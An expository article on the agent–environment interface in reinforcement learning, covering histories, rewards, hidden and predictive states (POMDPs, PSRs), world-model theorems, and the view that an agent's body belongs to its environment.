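# The agent-environment interface: observations, actions, states and the place of the body

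## Actions, observations and histories

The agent–environment interface is the standard way of describing a system that makes decisions. It splits the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. After each action, the agent receives an observation from the environment. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, is based on this split. Control engineering uses it too, but Sutton and Barto (2018) note in their widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that engineers call the agent a "controller", the environment a "plant" and an action a "control signal". The split fits a chess program and its opponent easily, but how well it fits an animal, or a robot that can damage its own computer, is disputed.

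Formally, an *interface* is a pair of sets $(A, O)$, where $A$ contains the actions available to the agent and $O$ the observations it can receive. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, require both sets to be finite and to have at least two members. An agent with only one action would have nothing to choose, and it would learn nothing from an observation if only one were possible.

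Suppose a thermostat controls one heater in one room. The textbook section *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments* counts such a device as an agent because it senses the world, turns the heater on or off, and was built by its designer to prefer a pleasant temperature. Its interface consists of the actions $A$ = {on, off} and the observations $O$ = {cold, warm, hot}.

A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. If the thermostat has switched the heater on, read cold, switched it on again and read warm, the history is (on, cold, on, warm). The empty sequence, before anything has happened, is also a history. Each step has six possible action-observation pairs, so there are 216 possible histories of three steps. Abel and colleagues let the agent act first, whereas in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, the environment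 sends the first signal. Neither work treats this difference as important.

An environment is a function $e$ that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability distribution over observations. An agent is a function $\lambda$ that takes a history and returns a probability distribution over actions. The definitions have the same form, so swapping $A$ and $O$ turns an agent into an environment. Many researchers call $\lambda$ a *policy*, and Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) see no real distinction between an agent and its policy in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

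Suppose the room behaves like this (the table gives only the rows that the example needs):

| Heater now | What went before | cold | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| on | last reading cold | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| on | last reading warm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| off | last reading warm, heater on in the previous step | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| off | last reading warm, heater off in the previous step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

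The two "off" rows differ because a heater that was just running still gives off some heat, so $e$ takes a whole history and not just the latest reading. Some environments need much less history. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), each action picks a biased coin and tosses it, and the past doesn't affect the next result. In the paper's other example, a dialogue, actions and observations are both text messages, and the likely reply to a question depends on the messages before it.

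The thermostat is slightly unreliable. It switches the heater on with probability 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after a cold reading, 0.2 after a warm one, and 0 after a hot one.

Now the two functions can run against each other. At the start $\lambda$ gives "on" a probability of 0.5, and the heater goes on. Given that action, $e$ puts 0.5 on cold, and the reading is cold. After a cold reading $\lambda$ gives "on" 0.9, the heater stays on, and warm comes up with probability 0.7. After a warm reading $\lambda$ gives "off" 0.8. The heater goes off, but it was on a step ago, so the room stays warm with probability 0.8. The result is a single stream of experience, to which agent and environment contribute by turns, and its probability is the product of all six terms:

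$$P(\text{on, cold, on, warm, off, warm}) = \underbrace{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}_{\text{agent: } 0.36} \times \underbrace{0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8}_{\text{environment: } 0.28} \approx 0.10$$

In general, writing $h_{k-1}$ for the history before step $k$,

$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \lambda(a_k \mid h_{k-1}) \; e(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

This factorisation is useful because either the agent or the environment can change without affecting the other's terms. If the thermostat is replaced with a reliable one, which always switches on at the start and after a cold reading and always switches off otherwise, the agent terms all become 1 and the same history has probability 0.28. If the thermostat's switch is stuck at "on", the history is impossible. The room's three terms are the same in both cases.

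The 0.28 is the probability of reading cold, warm, warm when somebody works the switch by hand in the order on, on, off, regardless of the temperature. It includes no probability for the actions, because an environment doesn't assign them any. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning in arbitrary environments, warns in a footnote that an environment is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Suppose instead that a visitor watches the unreliable thermostat turn the switch on, on, off and has to guess the readings. Over all possible readings, that switching pattern has a probability of about 0.18, and the pattern together with cold, warm, warm has a probability of 0.10. The visitor should therefore give cold, warm, warm a probability of 0.10/0.18, or roughly 0.56. This is twice 0.28 because the thermostat's choices are evidence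 about what it has read.

A policy must also specify what to do after histories that its own earlier choices rule out, a requirement that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) makes explicit. The reliable thermostat never switches on after a warm reading, yet $\lambda$ must still specify what it would do next if it had. Over three steps, the thermostat could face 43 different histories when it chooses an action. Because a policy must cover all of them, there are nearly nine trillion possible policies, even counting only those that never choose at random.

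Research on language models now uses the same split between agent terms and environment terms. When a model acts as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results, the record contains both its own text and the environment's responses. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares training on the actions alone with training that also makes the model predict each observation from the history and the latest action, so that it learns $e$ as well as $\lambda$. The two tasks changed the model's parameters in similar directions at first, but soon in nearly unrelated ones. Training only on actions left the model worse at predicting terminal feedback than it was before, so a good fit to the agent terms does not ensure a good fit to the environment terms, at least in this setting.

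### Where the reward enters

A *reward* makes it possible to tell a good history from a bad one. It is a number that the agent receives with an observation, and the agent is meant to make the total as large as possible. *Universal Intelligence* includes the reward in the environment's signal, which makes the signal a *percept*, an observation paired with a reward. The paper's example percepts, (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3), also suit a thermostat. With these numbers the three-step history earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Over an endless stream the total could be infinite, so a common remedy is to multiply each reward by a constant factor below 1 for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42 now. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses percepts in this sense, as does most work on universal artificial intelligence,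 the theory built around an idealised agent called AIXI.

Sutton and Barto treat the reward as a separate signal from the environment. They grant that an animal or robot presumably computes its rewards inside its body, but they place that computation outside the agent because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will would have no task. Lu and colleagues do not require the environment to send a reward. They compute it as a function of the history, the action and the new observation, and this function expresses which outcomes are preferred. Abel and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, leave open where the reward comes from. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which applies the same definitions to software that operates a phone, allows rewards to come from either the agent or the environment.

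For the thermostat this is only a matter of notation, since the reading determines the reward. It matters more when the reading does not determine the reward. For example, the reward might be the household's comfort, which the thermostat observes only when someone is home to press a button. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers such cases, where the agent observes its reward only sometimes, or never, and its actions may affect whether it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the agent from a designer who sets the rewards and may observe more than the agent can.

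Language-model training can leave the reward out of the history entirely. In the set-up that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, the history contains only the prompt and the text so far, and the probability of a response is the product of the policy's probabilities for each token. The reward is used afterwards to weight the update to the model. Because it is never an input to the policy, rewards can be assigned at random without changing the rest of the procedure.

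### Why time comes in steps

Dividing a history into discrete turns can look artificial when the environment changes continuously, as a warming room does. Sutton and Barto use discrete steps for simplicity, and they note that a step need not be a fixed length of time but can be any successive stage of deciding and acting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies anyway. Both replies seem adequate to the worry about continuity, but neither addresses the further assumption that the environment does not change while the agent works out its next action.

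The delay between observation and action is too short to matter for a thermostat, but it can decide the outcome for slower agents. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) observes that reasoning models are conventionally trained in environments that wait for them to act, and that this does little harm in programming and most computer use, where the environment waits anyway. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested models on 100 small video games, including one in which the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. They ran each game live, slowed down, or paused between observation and action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, passed 9.0% of the games live, 57.0% when the clock ran 64 times slower, and 75.0% when the game waited. When allowed to write code, it passed 31.0% live, using scripts that watched the screen and clicked on its behalf.

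That gap is as large as it is partly because the game-building process rejected any game that a player could beat without acting in real time. But the goal, controls and scoring were identical in all three conditions, so the difference comes from the clock alone.

The formalism can accommodate this with a small change. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) keeps the environment and the total reward as they were and changes only the protocol. The environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then. If there is none, it applies a default, usually doing nothing. Time steps are still discrete, but the agent is now a procedure that takes time to run while the environment keeps advancing, rather than a function that returns its answer instantly.

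### What the formalism leaves out

The function $\lambda$ specifies what an agent does after each history, but not how it does it. *Universal Intelligence* says that the framework describes roles, and that the agent could be an algorithm, a function that no computer can evaluate, or a person pressing keys. A strip of bending metal and a microchip that switch the heater on in the same circumstances are therefore the same agent. Abel and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, contrast their definition with "mechanistic" accounts, which do take the machinery into account. $\lambda$ also leaves out the limits of an agent's memory, since it takes the entire history as its input, while no real thermostat stores every reading it has taken.

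The formalism also doesn't specify what the agent is made of, and this omission matters. It lets agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false of real-world agents, which are part of the environment and computed by it. If the heater overheats the thermostat's circuit board, it changes $\lambda$ without sending a reading, and the pair $(A, O)$ cannot represent this event.

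People disagree about this scheme on three questions. The first is what a *state* is. The room's behaviour depended on whether the heater was still giving off heat, which could be treated as a hidden condition of the room or as something to read off the history, and writers use "state" for both. The second is where the boundary between agent and environment goes. The temperature sensor inside the thermostat's casing could count as part of either. Sutton and Barto raise the same problem with driving, where the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, tyre torques or choices of destination. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. The thermostat also hangs on a wall of the room it heats, so the third question is whether a theory may treat the agent as outside the world at all.

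## State as a condition of the world or a summary of the past

A *state* is information that, given future actions, makes the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting what comes next. It can be a condition of the world or a summary of the past. In the thermostat's room, the heater's temperature helps to determine the next reading, although the thermostat cannot measure it. A condition of the room that includes this temperature can therefore serve as the state. The last reading and the last switch setting can also serve as the state, because together they predict the next reading and nothing earlier in the history improves the prediction.

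### Hidden states and beliefs

Much of reinforcement learning begins with the first description. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and an action moves it to another state with a certain probability. The states have the *Markov property*, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, if earlier states and actions add nothing to a prediction based on the present ones:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t).$$

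A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state and, usually, a reward. The agent sees the state, so it doesn't need to remember how it got there. The thermostat's readings alone lack the Markov property because they leave out whether the heater was just running. Pairing the last reading with the last switch setting gives a state that has the property, at least for the cases the room's table covered.

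If the agent cannot see the state, the model becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It adds a set of observations, a starting distribution over the states, and a function $Z(o \mid s', a)$ for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent can then keep a *belief state* $b$, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

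$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability that the action led to each possible state. Multiplying by $Z$ then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the results add up to 1. The denominator is also the probability of observing $o$ given the history and the action, so every POMDP determines an environment function $e$.

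The standard exercise is the tiger problem, from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a large reward behind the other. The agent can open a door, or it can pay a small cost to listen first. In the version that Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides, give to students, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. Listening does not move the tiger, so only $Z$ matters. Starting from an even chance, one sound on the left and then a second one give

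$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85, \qquad \frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

as the probability that the tiger is on the left. If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5. Each sound on the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound on the right divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The 1,024 possible sequences of ten sounds lead to just eleven beliefs.

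Suppose the reward is worth 10 and the tiger costs 100. If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth $110b - 100$ on average. This is −6.5 after one sound and about +6.7 after two that agree, so a single sound is not enough to act on. An agent that could see through the doors would always get 10. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, call this kind of shortfall irreducible, because no better use of the same observations can remove it. For a choice between two actions they derive its exact size,

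$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}\,|\delta| - |\mathbb{E}\,\delta|\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the costs of the two actions in the actual hidden state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under the belief. With the tiger, $\delta$ is either 110 or −110. After two agreeing sounds the formula gives ½(110 − 103.4), or 3.3, which is the gap between 10 and 6.7.

The shortfall is zero whenever the same action is best in every state consistent with the observations. For example, a visitor who only wants to leave the building loses nothing by not knowing which door hides the tiger. Meng and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which an object's hidden orientation and its mirror image produce the same measured positions but require opposite actions. Even perfect knowledge of the physics does not help an agent choose between those actions.

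### Predictions in place of hidden states

A belief state is a function of the history, so an agent in a POMDP also acts on a summary of its past, but that summary describes things the agent never observes. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed building the state from observable things alone. They start with *tests*, which are sequences of actions and observations that the agent could try out. "Listen, hear left" is a test, and so is "listen, hear left, listen, hear left". The prediction for a test is the probability that its observations occur, in order, if the agent takes its actions. A *predictive state representation* (PSR) is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for any other test.

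If an agent in the tiger problem believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left, the probability that it will hear the tiger on the left when it next listens is $0.85b + 0.15(1-b) = 0.15 + 0.7b$. Each probability can be calculated from the other. The second probability concerns only what the agent would hear, so an agent could use it without any concept of a tiger.

It may seem surprising that a few tests can stand in for all of them. Singh, James and Rudary, in *Predictive State Representations* (2004), explain it with a construct that they call the *system-dynamics matrix*. It has a row for every possible history, a column for every possible test, and in each cell the prediction for that test after that history. The matrix is infinite in both directions. Since it contains every prediction about the environment, Singh and colleagues regard it as the system itself and not as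 a model of it. A corner of the matrix for the tiger problem looks like this:

| Sounds so far | Next sound left | Next sound right | Next two sounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.373 |
| left | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.618 |
| left, left | 0.829 | 0.171 | 0.701 |

In every row, the last entry is 0.8725 times the first minus 0.1275 times the second. The same weights work after any history, so an agent that knows the first two predictions doesn't need to store the last one.

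Suppose a POMDP has $k$ hidden states. The prediction for a test after a history is the average of the test's predictions from each hidden state, weighted by the belief. The matrix $D$ is therefore a product $BU$. $B$ has a row for each history, containing the $k$ numbers of the belief state, and $U$ has a row for each hidden state, containing the probability of every test from that state. $D$ therefore has rank at most $k$, so there are at most $k$ columns from which all the others can be produced as fixed weighted sums. The tests for those columns are the *core tests*, and their predictions make up the state. So $k$ tests are always enough for a POMDP with $k$ hidden states, a bound that Littman and colleagues had already proved by a different construction.

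The agent can also update these predictions without referring to hidden states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new prediction for a core test $q$ is the old prediction for the longer test "$a$, $o$, then $q$" divided by the old prediction for "$a$, $o$". Both are weighted sums of the predictions the agent already has.

Littman and colleagues illustrate the approach with a problem called float/reset, in which five states lie in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random (at either end it may stay put) and always returns the observation 0. The action "reset" moves the system to the rightmost state and returns 1 only if the system was already there. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to return 1. With each successive float, the probability that a reset would return 1 becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching 0.2.

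A model that remembers only the last few steps cannot get this right, because after enough floats it has lost track of when the last reset happened. A POMDP gets it right with a belief over five states. A PSR gets it right with five tests: reset and see 1, float once and then reset and see 1, and so on up to four floats. When the agent floats, each prediction moves up one place in the list, since what was two floats away is now one float away. Only the last place needs arithmetic. If the old predictions are $p_0$ to $p_4$, the new last one is

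$$0.0625\,p_0 - 0.0625\,p_1 - 0.75\,p_2 + 0.75\,p_3 + p_4.$$

Starting from 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, this gives 0.3125, the next number in the series.

Five predictions are the minimum only if the calculations must be weighted sums. The first two predictions fix the agent's place in the series, because no pair of neighbouring values occurs twice, so two could be enough for a nonlinear rule. Singh and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a rotating register of $k$ bits with only the leftmost visible. The agent can flip that bit or rotate the register in either direction. A POMDP for it requires $2^k$ states and a linear PSR requires $2^k$ tests, but a nonlinear PSR requires only $k+1$, which for ten bits is 11 instead of 1,024.

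The weights in a PSR can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP, and this lets PSRs represent more systems. Singh and colleagues cite a system devised by Herbert Jaeger. Its matrix has rank 3, so three predictions describe it exactly, but no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce it.

### Summaries that an agent can afford

Belief states and predictive states are both exact, and for an environment like the World Wide Web no agent could compute either. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, start from what an agent can afford. It has bounded memory and bounded time per step, so it keeps an *agent state* $X_t$ and discards the rest of the history. It updates this state step by step,

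$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, U_{t+1}),$$

where $A_t$ is the latest action, $O_{t+1}$ the new observation and $U_{t+1}$ any random number that the agent generates for itself. They divide the agent state into an aleatoric part, which describes the agent's current situation, an epistemic part, which holds what it has learned about the environment, and an algorithmic part for such things as an internal clock. In DQN, a program that learned to play arcade games, the aleatoric part is simply the last few video frames.

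An agent state does not need the Markov property. One of the paper's examples is a service station whose agent tracks only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays $1. Slow service is free and finishes at each step with probability 1/2, while fast service costs $0.50 a step and finishes at once. The longest wait among the last dozen customers affects how many new ones arrive, but the agent's two-valued state does not record this. Two simple agents that estimated arrival rates stayed with slow service forever. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state, eventually learned that fast service earns more, even though its state could not represent the reason.

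Dong and colleagues prove a bound on the *regret* of such an agent, meaning the total reward that it loses compared with the best possible policy. Let $|S|$ be the number of aleatoric states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Let $\tau$ be the averaging time, which measures how long one must watch the best policy based on aleatoric states before its average reward settles down. The remaining quantity is the *distortion* $\Delta$. Two histories that lead to the same aleatoric state may differ in how valuable an action really is, and $\Delta$ is the largest such difference. If $\Delta$ is zero, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

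$$\left(\sqrt{|S||A|} + \tau\right)T^{4/5} + |S||A|\,T^{1/5} + \tau^5,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If $\Delta$ is not zero, the loss per step eventually falls to $4\Delta$ or less. They also show that in some environments every policy based on the aleatoric state loses at least $\Delta$ per step, so the agent does nearly as well as its summary permits.

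The bound includes neither the number of states in the environment nor the time it would take to evaluate a truly optimal policy. This is an advance over earlier bounds, which grow with one or the other and are therefore useless when both are practically infinite. The bound still depends on the environment through $\Delta$ and $\tau$. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1 per step, and the bound guarantees nothing once $\Delta$ reaches 0.25. A crude summary of a rich environment could easily have a larger $\Delta$ than that. Dong and colleagues also assume that the rule for updating the aleatoric state is fixed in advance, which they name as a limitation because some of the best agents learn the rule as they go.

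### What is left to dispute

Models that treat state as a condition of the world and models that treat it as a summary of the past can each be translated into the other's terms. Dong and colleagues treat histories as states when they define the values that their agent has to estimate. From history $h$, action $a$ leads to the longer history $hao$ with probability $e(o \mid h, a)$. Histories trivially have the Markov property because each one contains its own past, so any environment is an MDP. In the other direction, a POMDP determines an environment function, and Lu and colleagues observe that a designer can treat an environment of any inner complexity as though it drew its observations from that function. No stream of actions and observations could be evidence for one description over the other. The remaining disagreements are about learning, size and reference.

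An agent can't learn from full histories by repetition, because each history occurs only once. Hidden states do recur, but Littman and colleagues argue that they are hard to learn from data, because they start out as interchangeable labels and a learning program can get stuck with a poor way of assigning them. Tests have a definite meaning from the start, and an agent can check a prediction by carrying out the test. In 2001, Littman and colleagues hoped this would make learning easier, but they left the demonstration to future work. They also noted that what an agent observes depends on how it behaves, which violates independence assumptions that the available learning method required.

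Most of the systems that have since done well use neither method. DQN uses recent frames, and MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and arcade games, updates its state with a trained neural network. Nobody specifies which hidden condition or test each number in such a network represents. This favours the view of state as a summary of history, but not the specific proposal to build that summary from test predictions.

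In principle, PSRs have the advantage in size. A PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has states, and in the register example it can need exponentially fewer numbers. However, that saving depends on a nonlinear update rule, and finding one may be harder than storing the extra numbers.

How small a state can be also depends on its purpose. Meng and colleagues consider an agent with two actions, each of which sends an object to an uncertain place on a plane, where the cost is the squared distance from a goal $g$. The difference in expected cost between the two actions is

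$$\kappa - 2\,g \cdot d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two average landing points and $\kappa$ is the difference between the average squared distances of the landing points from the origin. Since $d$ has two coordinates, three numbers are enough to choose the better action for every goal on the plane, however complicated the hidden physics. The average landing points would not be enough on their own, because an action with widely scattered results costs more. These three numbers do not satisfy the usual definition of a state, since they do not predict future observations. They are sufficient for deciding and insufficient for predicting, and an agent with limited memory may reasonably prefer that.

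The most philosophical dispute is over whether hidden states refer to anything real. Suppose a modeller splits the state "tiger on the left" into "tiger on the left, facing the door" and "tiger on the left, facing away", and both produce the same sounds and the same outcome when the door opens. The system-dynamics matrix does not change, so no experiment the agent could run would reveal whether the extra distinction is correct. Someone who holds that only actions and observations are given will conclude that hidden states are a bookkeeping device. The natural reply is that a zookeeper can walk behind the doors and look. This seems right, but it establishes that the state is real through the zookeeper's observations, not the agent's, so a state is hidden only relative to a particular interface.

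The distinction matters in practice when a goal concerns something the agent does not observe. Suppose a thermostat's reward is the household's comfort. Two houses in which nobody ever presses the comfort button could give the same readings after every history, even though one household is comfortable and the other is miserable. A predictive state computed from the thermostat's tests is identical in the two houses, so anyone who cares about comfort needs a state that distinguishes them. Hidden states are hard to do without in such cases, though they are redundant where everything that matters eventually shows up in the observations.

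### Whether a capable agent must contain a model

An agent whose designer gives it no model of the environment might still have to acquire one to perform well. Recent research calls this a *world model*, a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds surprisingly ambiguous, since it can refer to anything from video generators to learned simulators. The idea goes back to cybernetics, where Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from their "good regulator" theorem that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that a good regulator's policy is deterministic, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model".

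Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an approximation of the transition function $T$ with bounded error. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that its transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can have several stages, and the number of stages is its depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible policy.

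The proof extracts $T$ by offering the agent a choice. Suppose pressing a button in a certain state opens a gate with probability 0.7. The goal is to press the button ten times in that state, and the agent must commit itself with its first action to one of two outcomes: that the gate opens at most $k$ times, or that it opens more than $k$ times. With $k = 6$, "more" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.65. With $k = 7$ its probability drops to 0.38, and a competent agent switches. The switching point shows that the gate opens about seven times in ten, and an observer can learn this without looking inside the agent. With more stages the estimate improves, and its error is at most

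$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the gate, with $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Rare transitions are a partial exception, because the error can be large relative to their very small probabilities.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

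The result is strong, but it assumes a highly competent agent. The goals in the proof in effect test the agent's knowledge of transition probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that does well on all of them has those probabilities somewhere in its policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also need not show up in a system's explicit predictions. The theorem concerns what an observer could infer from choices over a large family of goals, so it is consistent with the poor predictions of terminal feedback in *Don't Mask the Environment*.

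The important assumption for the dispute about states is that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. (An agent that tossed a coin between the two commitments would always do at least half as well as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing.) The transition probabilities between hidden states can still be recovered, even if every hidden state produces the same observation.

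Cifuentes explains this apparent paradox. The goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. Delay carries no penalty, so the agent uses its knowledge only to choose its first action and can then move at random until it has made the required attempts. An agent whose observations never vary could not have learned those probabilities from its observations, so a designer, or someone who reports its successes, would have to supply them. Cifuentes notes that when the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all.

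In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent needs when its goals do refer to observations, using tests in the sense of Littman and colleagues. The agent sees a history and bets on whether a test will succeed, and it only has to do well on average. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must remember the differences between histories that call for different confident bets.

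The tiger problem shows why. The probability that the next sound comes from the left is 0.85 after the sounds (left, left, left) and 0.26 after (right, right, left), but an agent that remembers only the last sound cannot distinguish the two sequences. If it bets both times that the next sound will come from the left, its chance of winning after the second sequence is 0.26, when it could have been 0.74. Averaged over the two sequences, it wins about a third less often than it could have, and no other way of betting based only on the last sound does better.

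Simple bets like these show only whether a probability is above or below one half, so they do not reveal the full predictive state. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this with different odds. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and average regret $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered predictions is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 1%.

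This procedure recovers a predictive state. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on all goals up to a given depth, so good performance does not single out one set of hidden states. If two agents both approach zero regret on the same bets and neither remembers more than it needs, their memories must be the same except for their labels. The agents then share a way of sorting histories, which the second position takes to be a state. This result depends on the choice of bets, because an agent need not keep a distinction that no bet tests.

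These theorems concern behaviour, but *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) provides evidence about the inside of a trained system. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences from a process with known hidden states. An ideal observer of this process would pass through belief states that form a fractal pattern. A linear projection of the network's internal activity closely reproduced this pattern, although nobody had trained the network to represent beliefs. The network predicted better when the match was closer.

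The process was tiny and the researchers knew the right answer in advance, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to networks trained on ordinary text. The finding also does not show that the network represents hidden states as such. Predictions for tests are weighted sums of the probabilities in a belief state, as in the matrix product $BU$, and with enough independent tests the belief can be calculated from the predictions. A linear projection that finds one will therefore find the other. In the tiger problem, the same activity could encode a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left or a probability of 0.745 that the next sound will come from the left.

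## The body as part of the environment

Whether a state is hidden depends on the interface, which depends on where the boundary between agent and environment lies. A long-standing view in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines) and reinforcement learning places this boundary inside an animal's body rather than at the skin, which seems the obvious place. On this view, the animal's muscles, bones and sense organs belong to its environment.

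### One system, divided for convenience

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early statement of the view in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he wanted to explain how a nervous system that works like a machine can learn to behave adaptively. He starts from feedback. A kitten beside a fire moves because of the heat it feels, and its movement changes the heat it feels next. Walking on smooth pavement also involves feedback, although the brain may seem only to send commands to the legs. People with tabes dorsalis, a disease that blocks sensory signals on their way to the brain but spares the outgoing commands, have great difficulty walking, so the brain evidently relies on signals from the legs too.

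Ashby treats organism and environment as a single system because each affects the other, and the line between them becomes "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". Ashby grants that the anatomical boundary is unique and obvious, but a description of how the parts function doesn't single out one boundary. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can count as part of the mechanic or as one more piece of machinery the mechanic has to manage. Similarly, a chisel can count as part of the sculptor using it or as part of the environment, and even the bones in the sculptor's arm can count as environment for the nervous system.

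The most persuasive of these examples is a child learning to eat, because a tongue, unlike an artificial arm, cannot be dismissed as a foreign object. The child must learn to grasp a piece of bread and to chew without biting its tongue, so bread and tongue are both environment for the cerebral cortex. Ashby points out elsewhere in the book that no movement of the tongue is right or wrong in itself. The same movement may be wrong as the teeth meet and right as they part, and the cortex has to learn the difference. Ashby then applies the same idea further inside the body. A child must learn to play without exhausting itself and to talk without getting out of breath, and one group of neurons can be the environment of another.

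Moving the line between agent and environment does not change how the whole system behaves. A description of a cyclist includes the angle of the handlebars and the angle at which the rider leans. Ashby assigns the handlebars to the environment and says that the lean can go on either side. The rider falls in the same circumstances either way. The argument therefore shows that one may treat the body as part of the environment, but not that one should. Ashby defends the more unusual divisions only as a verbal convenience.

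### The limit of control

Sutton and Barto hold that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" lies outside it. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors are therefore usually part of the environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The best argument for this is that a body responds to commands in ways its owner has to learn. An infant waving its arms is learning what they do, just as it learns what a rattle does. The result of a command depends partly on how strong, tired or cold the arm is, so the arm contributes to the environment function $e$.

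In one of their examples, a learning agent inside a robot that collects empty drink cans decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. It observes only whether the battery is high or low. If it searches when the battery is low, the battery may run flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The arm, gripper, navigation system and battery are all part of this agent's environment, although they belong to the same robot.

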